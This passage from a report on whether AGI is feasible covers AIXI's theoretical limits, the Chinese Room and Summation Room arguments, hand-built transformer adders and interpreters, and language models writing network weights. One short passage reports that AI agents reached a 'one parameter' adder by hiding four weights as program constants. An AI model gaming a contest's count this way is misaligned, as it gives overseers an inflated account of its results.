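Legg also shows that only sequences that are extremely slow to compute require a complex predictor. One short program can learn every sequence whose *n*th bit takes fewer than 2^*n* steps to generate, apart from a limited number of early bits. After seeing *n* bits, it runs every program of up to *n* bits for 2^(*n*+1) steps and copies the first one that matches the sequence so far. This supports the claim that a very general predictor can be simple, but this one is too slow to use. After 100 bits, its next prediction would take about 6 × 10^60 steps, or about 2 × 10^35 years on a computer doing a billion billion steps a second.

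The original proof applies again if the predictor has to be fast. Flipping each predicted bit takes almost no time, so for every fast predictor, a program about as fast can generate a sequence that the predictor always gets wrong.

A further theorem shows that once *n* is larger than roughly 1,000 bits, no proof can establish that a particular program learns every sequence of complexity up to *n*. Otherwise, a short program could search through all possible proofs, find the first such predictor and print it. The predictor would have a short description, which contradicts the earlier theorem.

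### Is AIXI the best possible agent?

The argument from MC-AIXI also assumes that AIXI is the best general agent. AIXI gives more weight to shorter programs, but a program's length depends on the programming language, represented by U in the formula. For pure prediction, the choice of language doesn't matter much in the long run. If it takes 1,000 bits to translate from one language to another, switching between them can add only a limited number of mistakes.

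For an agent that acts, the choice of language can be disastrous, as Leike and Hutter proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015). They start with any computable policy, such as doing nothing, and construct a language in which a particular environment has a very short program. That environment is normal as long as the agent follows the policy, but if the agent ever deviates, its reward is zero forever. With this language, AIXI begins almost certain that it is in that environment, so it follows the policy and never gets the evidence that would correct its belief.

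Suppose rewards range from 0 to 1 and AIXI is 99% sure of the punishment. It then expects at most 0.01 from trying something new, even if doing so would earn the maximum. It will stick to any policy it expects to earn more than that. If the policy predicts only a third of the bits in a sequence correctly, so will AIXI, which is worse than tossing a coin. A language in which ordinary programs are only about seven bits longer is enough to cause this.

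Hutter proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter later showed that every agent, even one that always presses the same button, has this property, because for any agent there is an environment that rewards exactly what it does and punishes everything else.

The proofs of these results use contrived languages, which Leike and Hutter call unnatural, so they don't show that AIXI would behave stupidly with a sensible one. But nobody has found a principled way to exclude the contrived languages. One could require that the language be easy to translate into an ordinary one, but somebody would then have to choose the ordinary one. Adding more exploration helps, though it can lead an agent to take actions it knows are probably very harmful or dangerous. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is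 a relative theory of intelligence, which depends on the choice of U.

### AIXI in 2025 and 2026

AIXI is still a reference point for theorists. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report whose authors include Hutter and Legg, treats Universal AI as the theoretical endpoint of machine intelligence and uses it as formal grounding for discussing systems more capable than large organisations of people. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes AIXI as a theoretical gold standard for a single agent but acknowledges the problem that Leike and Hutter found.

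Practical approximations have advanced more slowly. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) calls them a key area of interest and cites the 2011 version of MC-AIXI. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) introduces AIQI, an agent that predicts the total reward that will follow an action, without modeling its environment or predicting each observation. The total is rounded down to one of a fixed number of levels. With ten levels, for example, 0.37 counts as 0.3.

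The leading AI systems of 2026 are large neural networks that were not developed from MC-AIXI. Veness and David Silver, who both worked on MC-AIXI, also contributed to a DeepMind system, published in 2015, that learned to play 49 Atari games from screen pixels. That system used a neural network instead of suffix trees, which overcame much of the difficulty with images but brought it no closer to considering every possible program.

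### Generality without competence

A program that presses buttons at random is extremely general, because it can attempt any task that has buttons, but it is bad at nearly all of them. Generality in this sense takes only a line or two of code, just as even a very small computer can be Turing-complete. MC-AIXI is far more impressive because it gets better with experience, but it is competent only in environments where a short stretch of recent history is enough to predict what comes next.

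Knowledge of a particular environment often matters more than generality. Bill Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that some agents do better than AIXI on Earth because they start out knowing a lot about it. Google's self-driving system would drive better than AIXI, which would have to learn what a road is while driving, but Google's system would do worse in environments unrelated to driving.

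Designers who want a practical system therefore tend to give up some generality. *ToyArchitecture* (Vítků, Dluhoš and colleagues, 2019) deliberately builds in assumptions about the physical world, such as that nearby things affect each other more than distant ones. Language models instead acquire the necessary knowledge by training on enormous amounts of data. AIXI's one-line definition doesn't contain this knowledge, so it has to come from the design or the data. MC-AIXI's code was general enough to attempt all nine problems, but it still needed five million cycles to play poker well with a deck of three cards.

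## The Summation Room: lookup tables, calculators and addition

A pocket calculator is far less general than MC-AIXI, but it gives correct sums. Correct sums may prove that a device can add, or only that somebody stored the answers in it, depending on how many different sums it might have to do. Philosophers have long argued over a similar question about conversation.

John Searle published the Chinese Room argument in 1980. He imagines himself locked in a room with a rule book for manipulating Chinese symbols he doesn't understand. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and by following the book he passes back answers so good that they take him for a Chinese speaker. Searle argues that a computer running a program does nothing more than this, so running a program can't by itself produce understanding. The most common objection, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's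 *The Chinese Room Argument*, is the Systems Reply, which holds that Searle is only part of a system and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the book and leave the room. He would then be the whole system, but he still wouldn't know what the Chinese word for hamburger means.

In 1981, Ned Block described a conversation machine that looks up every reply in a stored list. It is meant to pass the Turing Test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden partner and tries to tell whether it is a person. The programmers list everything the judge could type first and choose one sensible reply to each. They then do the same for everything the judge could type next, and so on until the list covers an hour of conversation. The list is finite because nobody can type infinitely fast. Block concluded that the machine would seem intelligent but have "the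 intelligence of a toaster". *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (McDermott, 2013) adds a stored delay to each reply, since a partner who instantly divided 40,803 by 203 would arouse suspicion.

### Book A: every sum in advance

These arguments are hard to judge because nobody knows what a rule book for Chinese would contain. *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?*, a 2009 paper by the computer scientist Hector Levesque, therefore moves the debate to addition, a task everyone understands. A person who can't add sits in a Summation Room. People pass in a sheet with twenty ten-digit numbers, and the person has to pass back their sum using only a book.

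Book A has ten billion chapters, each with ten billion sections, each with ten billion subsections, and so on to a depth of twenty. The person uses the first number to find the chapter, the second to find the section, and so on until the twentieth leads to the printed sum. Levesque considers it uncontroversial that this person isn't adding, any more than someone who phones a friend for the answer is. So far the example supports Searle and Block.

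But Book A needs 10^200 entries, because each of the twenty numbers has 10^10 possible values. Even if the universe had 10^100 atoms, as Levesque allows, each atom would have to store 10^100 sums. The usual estimate for the observable universe is only about 10^80. The order of the numbers doesn't affect their sum, so the reader could sort them first and the book could list each set only once, but it would still need about 4 × 10^181 entries.

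Storing only some of the answers doesn't work either. Levesque thought that 10^20 entries were about the most people could store, and a random list has a 1 in 10^180 chance of being among them. So if a small device correctly sums even one random list, a lookup table is not a credible explanation. A lookup table is credible if the device only adds pairs of three-digit numbers, because a million sums fit easily on a phone. Similarly, designers of AI tests keep questions secret because a model that has seen them may have memorised the answers.

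### Book B: a pamphlet that adds

Book B does the same job in a few pages, again for a reader who knows no arithmetic. It contains a table with ten rows and ten columns, both labelled 0 to 9, and four procedures:

- **PROC1** takes two digits and returns the two-digit number where their row and column meet. For 7 and 5, this is 12.
- **PROC2** takes a digit N and a three-digit number ABC. It applies PROC1 to N and C to get PQ, then to P and B to get RS, then to A and R to get UV. It returns VSQ.
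- **PROC3** starts with a three-digit number and uses PROC2 to bring in the digits of one column, one after another.
- **PROC4** applies PROC3 to each column from right to left, starting at 000. After each column, the reader writes down the last digit of the result and puts a 0 in front of the other two to get the next starting number. After the leftmost column, the reader writes down all three digits.

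Suppose the numbers are just 47, 85 and 96. PROC2 then does the following:

| Column | Digit | Number before | Number after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 7 | 000 | 007 |
| Right | 5 | 007 | 012 |
| Right | 6 | 012 | 018 |
| Left | 4 | 001 | 005 |
| Left | 8 | 005 | 013 |
| Left | 9 | 013 | 022 |

After the right-hand column, the reader writes down 8 and starts the left-hand column at 001. That column ends at 022, and the reader puts this in front of the 8 to get 0228, the correct sum. In the last row, PROC1 gives 12 for 9 and 3, then 02 for 1 and 1, then 00 for 0 and 0, and PROC2 assembles these into 022.

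The full task, adding twenty ten-digit numbers, takes 600 lookups in a table of 100 entries. At two seconds per lookup, the reader would finish in 20 minutes.

Levesque claims that whoever memorises Book B has learned to add, even if nobody tells them that the symbols are numbers. People can have an ability without knowing every description that fits it. For example, if Bob speaks French but doesn't know that it is Alice's first language, he can speak her first language without knowing that he can.

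Book B also uses a table, so using one doesn't rule out adding. With a table of 100 rows and columns, the reader could add two digits at a time, and in binary a table of four entries would be enough. Levesque even accepts a Book C, whose reader uses a device that stores the sums of all 10^20 pairs of ten-digit numbers, because he regards this as addition in base ten billion. For him, the important difference is that people could easily adapt Books B and C, but not Book A, to longer lists and longer numbers.

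Schoolchildren also combine memory with calculation. Šekrst and Skansi (2021), in *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?*, describe a child multiplying 771 by 81, who knows by heart that 7 times 8 is 56 but has to work out the rest. If she had memorised every product of three-digit numbers, she could answer at once, so extra memory can replace calculation time. Šekrst and Skansi say that a huge lookup table computes an answer without really solving the problem. The child both recalls and calculates, so the line between computing an answer and solving a problem is hard to draw sharply.

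### Does the argument extend to conversation?

Levesque next argues that no book could produce the sums without teaching its reader to add. Because a complete table is impossible, the reader has to split the numbers up, work on the parts and combine the results. Levesque would call any such procedure addition, however strange it looks, if it works for every list. He then asks why an unrestricted conversation in Chinese should be easier to fake than a 12-digit reply to a 200-digit message. If it isn't easier, nobody could memorise Searle's book without coming to understand Chinese, and Searle's answer to the Systems Reply fails.

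This is a strong argument against building Block's table in practice. Even if the judge had only 1,000 sensible things to say at each turn, there would be 10^81 possible conversations after 27 turns, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

The argument is weaker against Searle. Knowing how to add may just be the ability to carry out a suitable procedure on digits, but knowing Chinese also involves connecting words to things. Levesque grants that the reader of Book B may not know that the symbols stand for numbers, which is very close to what Searle says about his own symbols. Ruling out a table also doesn't prove that the person understands, because there are other alternatives. For addition, Levesque can say what the alternatives have in common, since the digits alone determine the answer. Nobody can do this for conversation, and he admits that we can only "wave our hands"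 about what a real book for Chinese would be like.

Searle may also be wrong to judge whether the program understands Chinese by whether the person following its rules does. According to the Virtual Mind Reply, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also discusses, running the program could create a separate mind that understands Chinese. For example, if someone asks the room in Chinese how tall it is, the answer won't be Searle's height.

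McDermott even disputes that Block's table would be unintelligent. Suppose scientists had a computer model of a mind, and a program worked out all of the model's replies in advance. The table would then be an optimised version of the model, and McDermott sees no reason to credit one with thought but not the other. Somebody would likewise have to do 10^200 additions to fill in Book A.

### Why size belongs in a claim about feasibility

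This report defines AGI by what a system can do, so AGI's feasibility depends less on whether the book's reader understands anything than on whether the book can exist. Levesque argues that it is vacuous to call something "possible in principle" because of Book A, since no such book can exist. The complete chess table is a less extreme case, since it would have fewer entries than the Earth has atoms. We learn little about achievable AI from a claim that some program would be generally intelligent unless the claim includes the program's size and response time.

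McDermott reports a similar defence of Turing by Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot. They argue that Turing only needed a test that works in the actual world, where Block's machine can't exist. The machine would be a problem for Turing if he had been defining thought, because a definition has to hold in every possible world.

A lookup table too large to build can still refute a claim that no program could do something. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, uses one against the physicist Roger Penrose, who argues from Gödel's incompleteness theorem that human mathematicians can do things no computer can. People judge each other to be conscious after exchanging a limited amount of information, which Aaronson generously caps at 10^20 bits. A table of every possible conversation of that length would be finite, so in the mathematical sense there is a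 program that people would judge to be conscious. Anyone who says that computers can't pass this test must therefore argue that every such program needs too much time or memory, or is too hard to find.

Computational complexity theory studies how the resources a task needs grow with its size. If the list in the Summation Room grows from twenty numbers to forty, the work required by Book B doubles, but the number of entries in Book A rises from 10^200 to 10^400. Tractability, the standard used in the Ingenia theorem, is only a rough guide to what is practical. As Aaronson acknowledges, for realistic *n* an exponential method that takes 1.00000001^*n* steps is far faster than one that takes *n*^10,000, though only the second counts as tractable.

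A sceptic could conjecture that any program able to pass the Turing Test needs resources that grow exponentially with the length of the conversation, so no program could do much better than a lookup table. Aaronson saw little hope of proving this, since nobody had proved even P ≠ NP. Today's language models are strong evidence against it, because a model with a trillion weights takes up about two terabytes and such models can converse at length on almost any subject. The mathematician Gil Kalai suggested to Aaronson that an efficient program might exist but that finding it would take exponential resources. Van Rooij and her colleagues later tried to prove something similar with the Ingenia theorem.

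Size can also be evidence about how a program works. Several of Searle's critics argue that a compact program that passes the test can't be storing all the conversations, so it must contain something like abstract concepts and methods of reasoning. Aaronson finds this reply very interesting but is reluctant to conclude that compactness could make a program conscious. The reply is more convincing as an argument about ability, and it resembles the inference that a small device must be calculating if it correctly adds twenty random numbers.

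### Yudkowsky's parable of Artificial Addition

Levesque could write Book B because people understand addition. In *Artificial Addition* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI writer and researcher, imagines a world where they don't. People there evolved an ability to add sheep, but nobody knows how it works. Experts entered addition facts into their calculators by hand for numbers up to a hundred, and the calculators give an error for "two hundred plus two hundred". The leading experts think it will take at least a century to build a calculator that adds as well as a 12-year-old.

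People in this world propose many ways to do better:

- Store enough facts to cover arithmetical common sense.
- Build a machine that learns sums by observing apples or by reading the Web.
- Evolve an adder, as nature did.
- Wait for computers as powerful as the brain, due on April 27, 2031, between 4:00 and 4:30 in the morning.
- Scan a brain and simulate the circuits that add.
- Train a neural network to add without knowing how it does so.

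The first proposal is a fair caricature of Cyc. Yudkowsky complains that nobody tries to find out what addition is. He concludes that clever ways of getting around ignorance don't work: "Until you know your idea will work, it won't."

His real-life example is Judea Pearl's work on reasoning with probabilities. If a burglar alarm goes off, there was probably a burglar, but if you then learn of a small earthquake nearby, there probably wasn't. Researchers had invented dozens of special logics to capture such inferences, and kept adding patches. Pearl represented causes and effects as a network and used ordinary probability theory, which handled all these cases together.

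### Language models took the route he mocked

Language models combine several of the proposals in the parable. They are neural networks that learn from text on the Web, using enormous computing power, and their developers don't know in detail how they work. Critics of the parable have pointed out that these models succeeded anyway. Inventors have often succeeded without a correct theory. The Montgolfier brothers built working hot-air balloons while believing that smoke made them rise.

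Yudkowsky's defenders reply that he was writing about understanding. They argue that a neural network that adds doesn't explain addition, and that people were already an example of intelligence that nobody could explain. This is a reasonable reading of much of the essay, but not of the sentence quoted above, which is about whether an idea will work.

Yudkowsky no longer holds the parable's claim that people must understand intelligence before they can build it. In 2023 he said that GPT-4 had in some ways gone a bit beyond where he expected the approach to scale. On a podcast whose transcript Aaronson posted on his blog, he describes AIs as "grown more than built" and expects the process to produce something smarter than people. He now regards the lack of understanding mainly as a danger. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, he and Nate Soares say in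 that 2025 book that AI researchers set out to discover the principles of intelligence, made slow progress and turned to growing systems instead. In an online supplement, *Intelligence Isn’t Ineffable*, they compare today's AI to alchemy and argue, perhaps rightly, that science can eventually explain intelligence.

### Does general intelligence have a short rule?

Addition has a short, complete rule. Book B fits in a pamphlet, and with small changes it works for any list of whole numbers. If general intelligence had such a rule, the parable would be good advice, because finding the rule would be most of the work and storing examples would be a distraction.

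Nobody has shown that general intelligence has a short description that is also fast enough to use. AIXI's definition is short, but no computer can carry it out. General intelligence may instead consist of many abilities and a great deal of knowledge, with no such description.

Learning from text is also a better route to intelligence than the parable suggests. A table of sums contains only answers, but people also write down explanations, plans and corrections, so a system that learns to predict their writing can pick up methods too. Even at addition, neural networks have done better than the parable implied. Researchers have trained small transformers to add numbers too long for any lookup table, and have built others by setting the weights by hand.

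## Transformers with weights set by hand: adders and program interpreters

In early 2026 the AI researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos asked two coding agents to train the smallest transformer they could that adds two ten-digit numbers with at least 99% accuracy. Claude Code produced a model with 6,080 parameters and Codex produced one with 1,644. He then turned the task into a public contest called AdderBoard. Entrants can train their model or set its weights by hand, so the contest compares what transformers can express with what they can learn through training, using the same task and test.

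An entry must work like a language model, using attention and writing the sum one digit at a time, with the digits already written as input. The code that runs the model must be generic enough to work for a different task with other weights. This stops entrants from aligning the digits or tracking the carry in ordinary code. A trained entry must get its weights from a general learning algorithm, but a hand-set entry can get them by any method. The parameter count includes each distinct parameter once, even if the model uses it in several places, and excludes fixed codes that mark positions.

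| | Smallest hand-set adder | Smallest trained adder |
|---|---|---|
| First trained entries | | 1,644 parameters |
| AdderBoard in April 2026 | 10 | 62 |
| Smallest reported by October 2026 | 5 | 57 |

In March, Zarechnev (2026) described in *MicroAdder* how he trained the 57-parameter model with Claude's help, but the April table lists only an earlier version with 67 parameters. *Infinity Machine* (Santhanalakshmi Ganesan, 2026) reports that an AI agent designed the 5-parameter model from the contest rules in eight minutes for $1.05. It gives the previous record as 10 parameters, or 6 by a disputed count.

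Ten parameters of 64 bits each hold only 640 bits, which is too few to store the answers for all 10^20 possible pairs of numbers. By the reasoning of the Summation Room, these models must be calculating.

Passing the test doesn't quite prove that a model can add, because long chains of carries, as in 9,999,999,999 + 1, are rare among random sums. Suppose that an adder works out each carry from only the three places to the right. It goes wrong when the two digits in each of those places add up to 9 and a carry arrives from further right. This happens in about one sum in 300, so the adder would pass with 99.7% accuracy. *181-parameter transformer-like models for 10-digit addition* sketches a design that uses only two places and puts its accuracy at 99.5%. That seems to be the accuracy per digit, since nearly 4% of whole sums would contain a mistake. The best entries got all 10,010 test sums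 right, and if an adder's weights were set by hand, one can also check its method.

### Inside the five-parameter adder

The model has one layer with two attention heads, which are attention operations that run side by side. It reads each number from the ones digit up, with a zero after each number, and writes its output in the same order. This puts digits in the same place, such as the two tens digits, 11 positions apart. The position code works like a clock hand that goes round once every 11 positions, so it points the same way for digits in the same place.

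The first head finds the next digits to add, one from each number, by attending one step ahead on this clock. Attention produces averages, so the head averages the two digits, and a parameter with the value 2 turns the average back into a sum.

The second head determines whether there is a carry. It reads the previous pair of digits and the digit the model wrote for them. If that pair produced a carry, the pair's sum minus the written digit is 10, or 9 if a carry had come in from the place below. Otherwise, the difference is 0 or −1. The head computes a third of the difference and compares it with 1.5, so any difference above 4.5 counts as a carry.

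The model then chooses a digit by using a second clock face, with the digits 0 to 9 spaced 36° apart. The score for digit *k* is

cos(36° × (*a* + *b* + carry − *k*)),

where *a* and *b* are the two digits to add. The cosine is largest when the angle is zero or a whole number of turns. If the total is 12, for example, it goes round once and lands on 2. People have to remember to write the 2 and drop the 10, but here the circle does it automatically.

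To add 58 and 67, the model goes through these steps:

| Place | Digits | Previous sum minus written digit | Carry | Total | Angle | Digit written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ones | 8, 7 | none | 0 | 15 | 540°, or 180° | 5 |
| Tens | 5, 6 | 15 − 5 = 10 | 1 | 12 | 432°, or 72° | 2 |
| Hundreds | 0, 0 | 11 − 2 = 9 | 1 | 1 | 36° | 1 |
| Thousands | 0, 0 | 0 − 1 = −1 | 0 | 0 | 0° | 0 |

The output is 0125 when read from the bottom up. The five parameters are the angle of 36°, the factor of 2, the threshold for a carry, and two numbers that make the attention and the carry test sharp.

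### What the parameter count leaves out

Most of what the designer knew about addition lies outside those five numbers. The position code has a period of 11 because the numbers have ten digits and a zero after them, and someone would have to know to change it to 21 for twenty-digit numbers. The order of the digits ensures that the model has processed each place before using the carry. The designer also chose to have one head look a step ahead and the other subtract the written digit. The model uses the 36° angle both to turn digits into angles and to turn angles back into digits, but the angle is counted only once.

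In their next session, Santhanalakshmi Ganesan's agents reached "one parameter" in two and a half minutes by writing the other four weights into the program as constants. They admitted that a reviewer might object, and under a stricter count, the total was still five.

People can also disagree about an honest design. *Building a Minimal Transformer for 10-digit Addition* presents a 36-parameter adder that reads numbers in the usual order. Its attention makes each digit count ten times as much as the next, so the model can hold the whole sum as a single value. To choose each digit of the answer, it subtracts the digits it has already written and picks the largest digit that fits into what is left. For 58 + 67, the value is 125. After writing the 1, the model has 25 left, which has room for two tens, so it writes 2. This method avoids carrying, but it needs numbers precise to at least 11 digits,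 and the 32-bit numbers common in computing are precise to about 7.

The builder counts 95 non-zero numbers in this model, or 36 ignoring those that only copy values. With more reuse and other conventions, the builder thinks that about 12 would be possible. Paradigm's *About the Addition Competition* describes a rival contest in which frozen weights and stored arrays of numbers also count. A record of five parameters is therefore a poor measure of how much information addition requires. It does show that a transformer with very few adjustable numbers can add if its designer already understands addition.

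### Programs written into weights

Setting weights one at a time is tedious, so researchers have automated it. RASP, a small programming language from 2021, has operations that match what a transformer does. One selects which positions to read, and another averages what is there. For example, to find what fraction of the letters so far are vowels, a RASP program marks each vowel with a 1 and every other letter with a 0, selects all the positions so far and averages the marks. In 2023 a compiler called Tracr turned such programs into transformer weights. Its makers built it to produce networks whose workings they already knew, so that they could test methods for explaining networks. *ALTA* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2025) introduced a similar language that also allows loops.

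A transformer compiled in this way does one task. In 2023, Angeliki Giannou and colleagues instead built an interpreter into the weights, so that the same transformer can run any program it receives as input. Their paper, *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers*, compares the input to a punchcard that holds both instructions and data. Each pass through the transformer carries out one instruction, and the output becomes the next input. The only kind of instruction subtracts one number from another and jumps to a different place in the program if the result is zero or less. That is enough to write any program, though the programs become very long.

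Turkcan (2026), in *Loom*, extended this design from one instruction to 22 and cut the number of layers from ten to eight. Loom can run programs written in a simplified version of the language C. When it reaches an instruction to add two numbers, it does the following:

1. Layer 1 fetches the instruction.
2. Layer 2 reads the two numbers and reverses the sign of the second.
3. Layer 3 follows pointers to other memory cells, if the instruction uses any.
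4. Layer 4 subtracts the second number from the first. Since the second has changed sign, this adds them.
5. Layer 5 writes the result into memory.
6. Layers 6 and 7 work out which instruction comes next.
7. Layer 8 rounds the stored values to exactly −1 or +1, the two values that stand for bits, so that small errors don't build up.

All 22 instructions use the same subtraction in layer 4. Layer 2 prepares the numbers so that subtracting them gives the right answer.

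The standard version of Loom has 4.7 million weights, but only about 8,000 are not zero. It has room for 928 instructions and 64 numbers of 8 bits each. It can run the game Snake, which takes about 84 instructions per move. On a good graphics card, each instruction takes 10 milliseconds, so a move takes about 0.84 seconds. Turkcan also wrote an ordinary program that executes the same instructions without the transformer, with identical results and in less time.

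### Attention as a way to look things up

Loom overwrites its memory, as a normal computer does, but a language model can only add to the text already there. In March 2026 the company Percepta described an interpreter that works under this restriction. It has 7 layers and represents each piece of text as 36 numbers, which is tiny by the standards of language models. Tzamos (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Computers?*, compares it to someone working in a notebook who can look back at earlier lines but never change them. To add 3 and 5, the model writes a line that stores 3, a line that stores 5, and a line with their sum, 8.

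To continue a long calculation, the model has to find the right earlier line. Attention can do this because it compares a query from the current position with a key at each earlier position, and reads from wherever they match best. Suppose the model gives the value stored at address *j* the key (2*j*, −*j*²), and looks up address *i* with the query (*i*, 1). Multiplying the corresponding numbers and adding the results gives a score of

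2*ij* − *j*² = *i*² − (*i* − *j*)².

The score is largest when the key's address *j* equals the address *i* being looked up. If the model looks up address 5, the key for address 5 scores 25 and the keys for 4 and 6 each score 24. Attention would normally mix the three values, so the interpreter uses a version that takes only the best match.

*A PyTorch Library of Turing-Complete Neural Networks* (Bates, 2026) uses a different method. Its software turns any Turing machine, which reads and writes symbols on a tape, into a transformer that imitates it. Each attention key is a binary number, and its score depends on how many bits match the query. The transformer can't erase old symbols, so to read a tape cell it searches for the latest step at which the machine wrote to that cell. It finds that step's number one bit at a time, with one attention layer for each bit, so imitating a machine that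 runs for up to 100 steps takes seven such layers.

Attention normally gets slower as the text gets longer, because it scores every earlier position. Percepta's keys are pairs of numbers, so they can be plotted as points on a sheet of paper. The best match always lies on the outer edge of the cloud of points, and a program can search that edge by repeatedly ruling out half of it. With a million points, this takes about 20 comparisons instead of a million. Tzamos reports more than 30,000 pieces of output per second on an ordinary processor. At up to five pieces per instruction, the interpreter carries out at least 6,000 instructions a second, while a laptop running the same program directly would carry out billions.

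Tzamos argues that a language model that hands its calculations to another program still can't calculate, just as people still can't fly even though they have built airplanes. If so, that is a reason to run a computer inside a transformer, even though the transformer already runs on one. Whether a model does its own calculations may affect how well it understands computation. It matters less for the feasibility of AGI, because a system that reliably uses a calculator can do the same tasks as one with a calculator in its weights.

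### From Turing-completeness to AGI

These constructions invite a short argument:

1. Transformers are Turing-complete, so they can run any program.
2. Some program is generally intelligent.
3. So a transformer with suitable weights and input can be generally intelligent.

The first premise is true with some qualifications. A transformer has to write out intermediate steps, because a single pass through its layers can do only a limited amount of work. It also needs room for everything it writes, and every real machine has limited room. The proofs also vary greatly in what they require. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (Brösamle and Eckstein, 2026) compares several of them. One covers a fixed-size transformer with the same kind of attention as language models, but the number of steps the transformer needs grows exponentially with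 the program's running time. If that number doubled with each step of the program, a 100-step program would need about 10^30 transformer steps.

Their own proof uses a transformer much closer to real models, whose number of layers and width grow slowly, with the logarithm of the program's running time. The transformer needs only a fixed multiple of the program's own number of steps. The 16-bit numbers common in today's models are precise enough for texts up to about 10^38 tokens long. If the model regularly summarises its work and continues from the summary, the text it has to look back at grows with the program's memory use instead of its running time.

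Landgrebe and Smith deny the second premise. Someone who accepts it already believes that AGI is possible in principle on an ordinary computer. For that person, the proofs about transformers add only that the transformer architecture does not rule it out.

One common explanation for why language models fail at hard Sudoku puzzles is that they write one piece of text at a time and can't take back a mistake. Percepta's interpreter also writes one piece at a time, but it ran a Sudoku solver and got every puzzle in its tests right. When the solver reaches a dead end, the model writes further steps that go back and try something else. This refutes the claim that writing one piece at a time makes such puzzles impossible, but it doesn't show why the trained models failed.

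The argument's conclusion is much weaker than it sounds, because nobody has written a generally intelligent program for the transformer to run. Loom's weights are the same whether it plays Snake or solves Sudokus, so if it ever ran such a program, nearly all the intelligence would be in the program. If source code for an AGI exists, so do weights that make a model output it. People sometimes suggest this as a shortcut, but the weights would only store the code, as a text file could.

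The argument also doesn't limit the program's size or running time. Hutter's time-limited version of AIXI, for example, is a program, but running it on a transformer wouldn't make it practical. A transformer that adds little to a program's running time helps only if the program was already fast enough.

The argument depends little on transformers, because it also applies to the Game of Life, a Turing-complete grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule. If some program is generally intelligent, then some starting pattern of cells is too, but nobody concludes that AGI research should look for that pattern. We would also expect transformers to be Turing-complete whether or not they lead to AGI, so the likelihood ratio of this evidence is close to 1.

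Transformers stand out because people know how to train them. Poggio Lab describes attention as a computer's way of reading memory and the small network after it as the processor, then asks who writes the program. In language models, the program comes from gradient descent. The case for transformers therefore depends on which programs gradient descent can find.

### What training finds

The AdderBoard results suggest that training can't find adders as small as those a designer can build, though it does better than one might fear. In April the smallest trained adder was about six times the size of the smallest hand-set one, and in the latest records it is eleven times the size. But the trained adders also shrank, from 1,644 parameters to 57. That is impressive because finding 57 working weights by luck would be hopeless. If each weight could take 65,536 values, there would be about 10^274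 settings.

This took human design as well as gradient descent. Zarechnev started with a 242-parameter model and shrank it in twelve steps. At each step he studied the trained weights and removed or merged parts that were idle or doing the same job. He also borrowed one idea from a hand-set adder and chose the training examples, starting with short numbers and including many sums with long carries. With an earlier mix of examples, only about one random starting point in ten led to a model that could add. After he increased the share of carries and then reduced it on a fixed schedule, all three starting points he tried succeeded, though three is a small sample.

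The ratio between the two records therefore depends on what the contest counts, how hard people have tried and how much they tell the model in advance. It is not a fixed measure of how many more parameters learning requires. In March, Zarechnev put the ratio at only 1.43, because he compared his model with hand-set adders of 36 to 40 parameters. Hand-set records have since fallen a long way.

An older experiment avoids some of these problems by varying the network's size systematically. In 2020 Jacob Springer and Garrett Kenyon trained small networks to predict the Game of Life, in which a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. Weights for this rule are easy to set by hand. If each live neighbour counts as 2 and the cell itself counts as 1 when alive, the cell will be alive at the next step if the total is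 5, 6 or 7. Springer and Kenyon worked out the smallest network that could predict a given number of steps, then trained networks of that size. These networks rarely learned the task, and changing the sign of a single starting weight could make training fail. Networks with substantially more parameters than necessary learned it consistently.

If the only problem is that training needs a network several times larger than the smallest possible one, developers can use a larger network, since an AGI doesn't need to be as small as possible.

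But a larger network doesn't always help. Shaw and colleagues used ALTA to write programs for addition and for parity, the odd-or-even task from *Perceptrons*. These programs work for inputs of any length, and the compiler turns them into weights, so a transformer can express them. A transformer trained on examples of inputs and correct answers still may not learn the same method. It may do well on lists as long as those it has seen but fail on longer ones. Shaw and colleagues therefore also tried training on the program's intermediate steps, which gives the model more information but requires someone to know the program already.

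Brösamle and Eckstein did something similar with Sudoku, training small transformers to imitate a standard search method and write out each step. Models that regularly summarised their progress reliably solved very hard puzzles. Models of the same size without summaries failed once the text became too long, though making them larger helped. So training can find at least some of what Percepta built by hand, if the examples demonstrate the method. Brösamle and Eckstein add that transformers still learn less than proofs show they can express. Their example is machines that read a string one symbol at a time and keep track of a simple state.

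In all these cases, somebody knew a correct solution before training began and could tell how far training fell short of it. Nobody knows such a solution for general intelligence. The builder of the 36-parameter adder doubts that training would ever find that design, partly because its very large output values would make training unstable. Training did find some other methods of adding, which are easier to learn. The builder also remarked, "I can hand code this one but not the one for writing poetry." Trained models do write poetry, although nobody could have set their weights by hand.

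## Game players and digit readers written by language models

The builder of the 36-parameter adder could hand-code addition but not poetry. One possible reason is that setting even a few thousand weights by hand is so slow that people run out of patience. Language models don't have this problem, and in autumn 2026 the best of them began to write the weights of small networks directly, without training them.

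In a blog post on November 2, Rikiya Takehi and colleagues at MIT described having a language model write the weights of a neural network, which they named weight-space programming. In their best-known experiment, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote a network of 20,486 weights that plays a miniature version of the arcade game Breakout, in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. Astra could read the game's source code but couldn't run anything, and had to give all the weights in a single reply. Its network scored 517. The MIT group reported that a network of the same design scored 25 after 500 million steps of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error towards a higher score.

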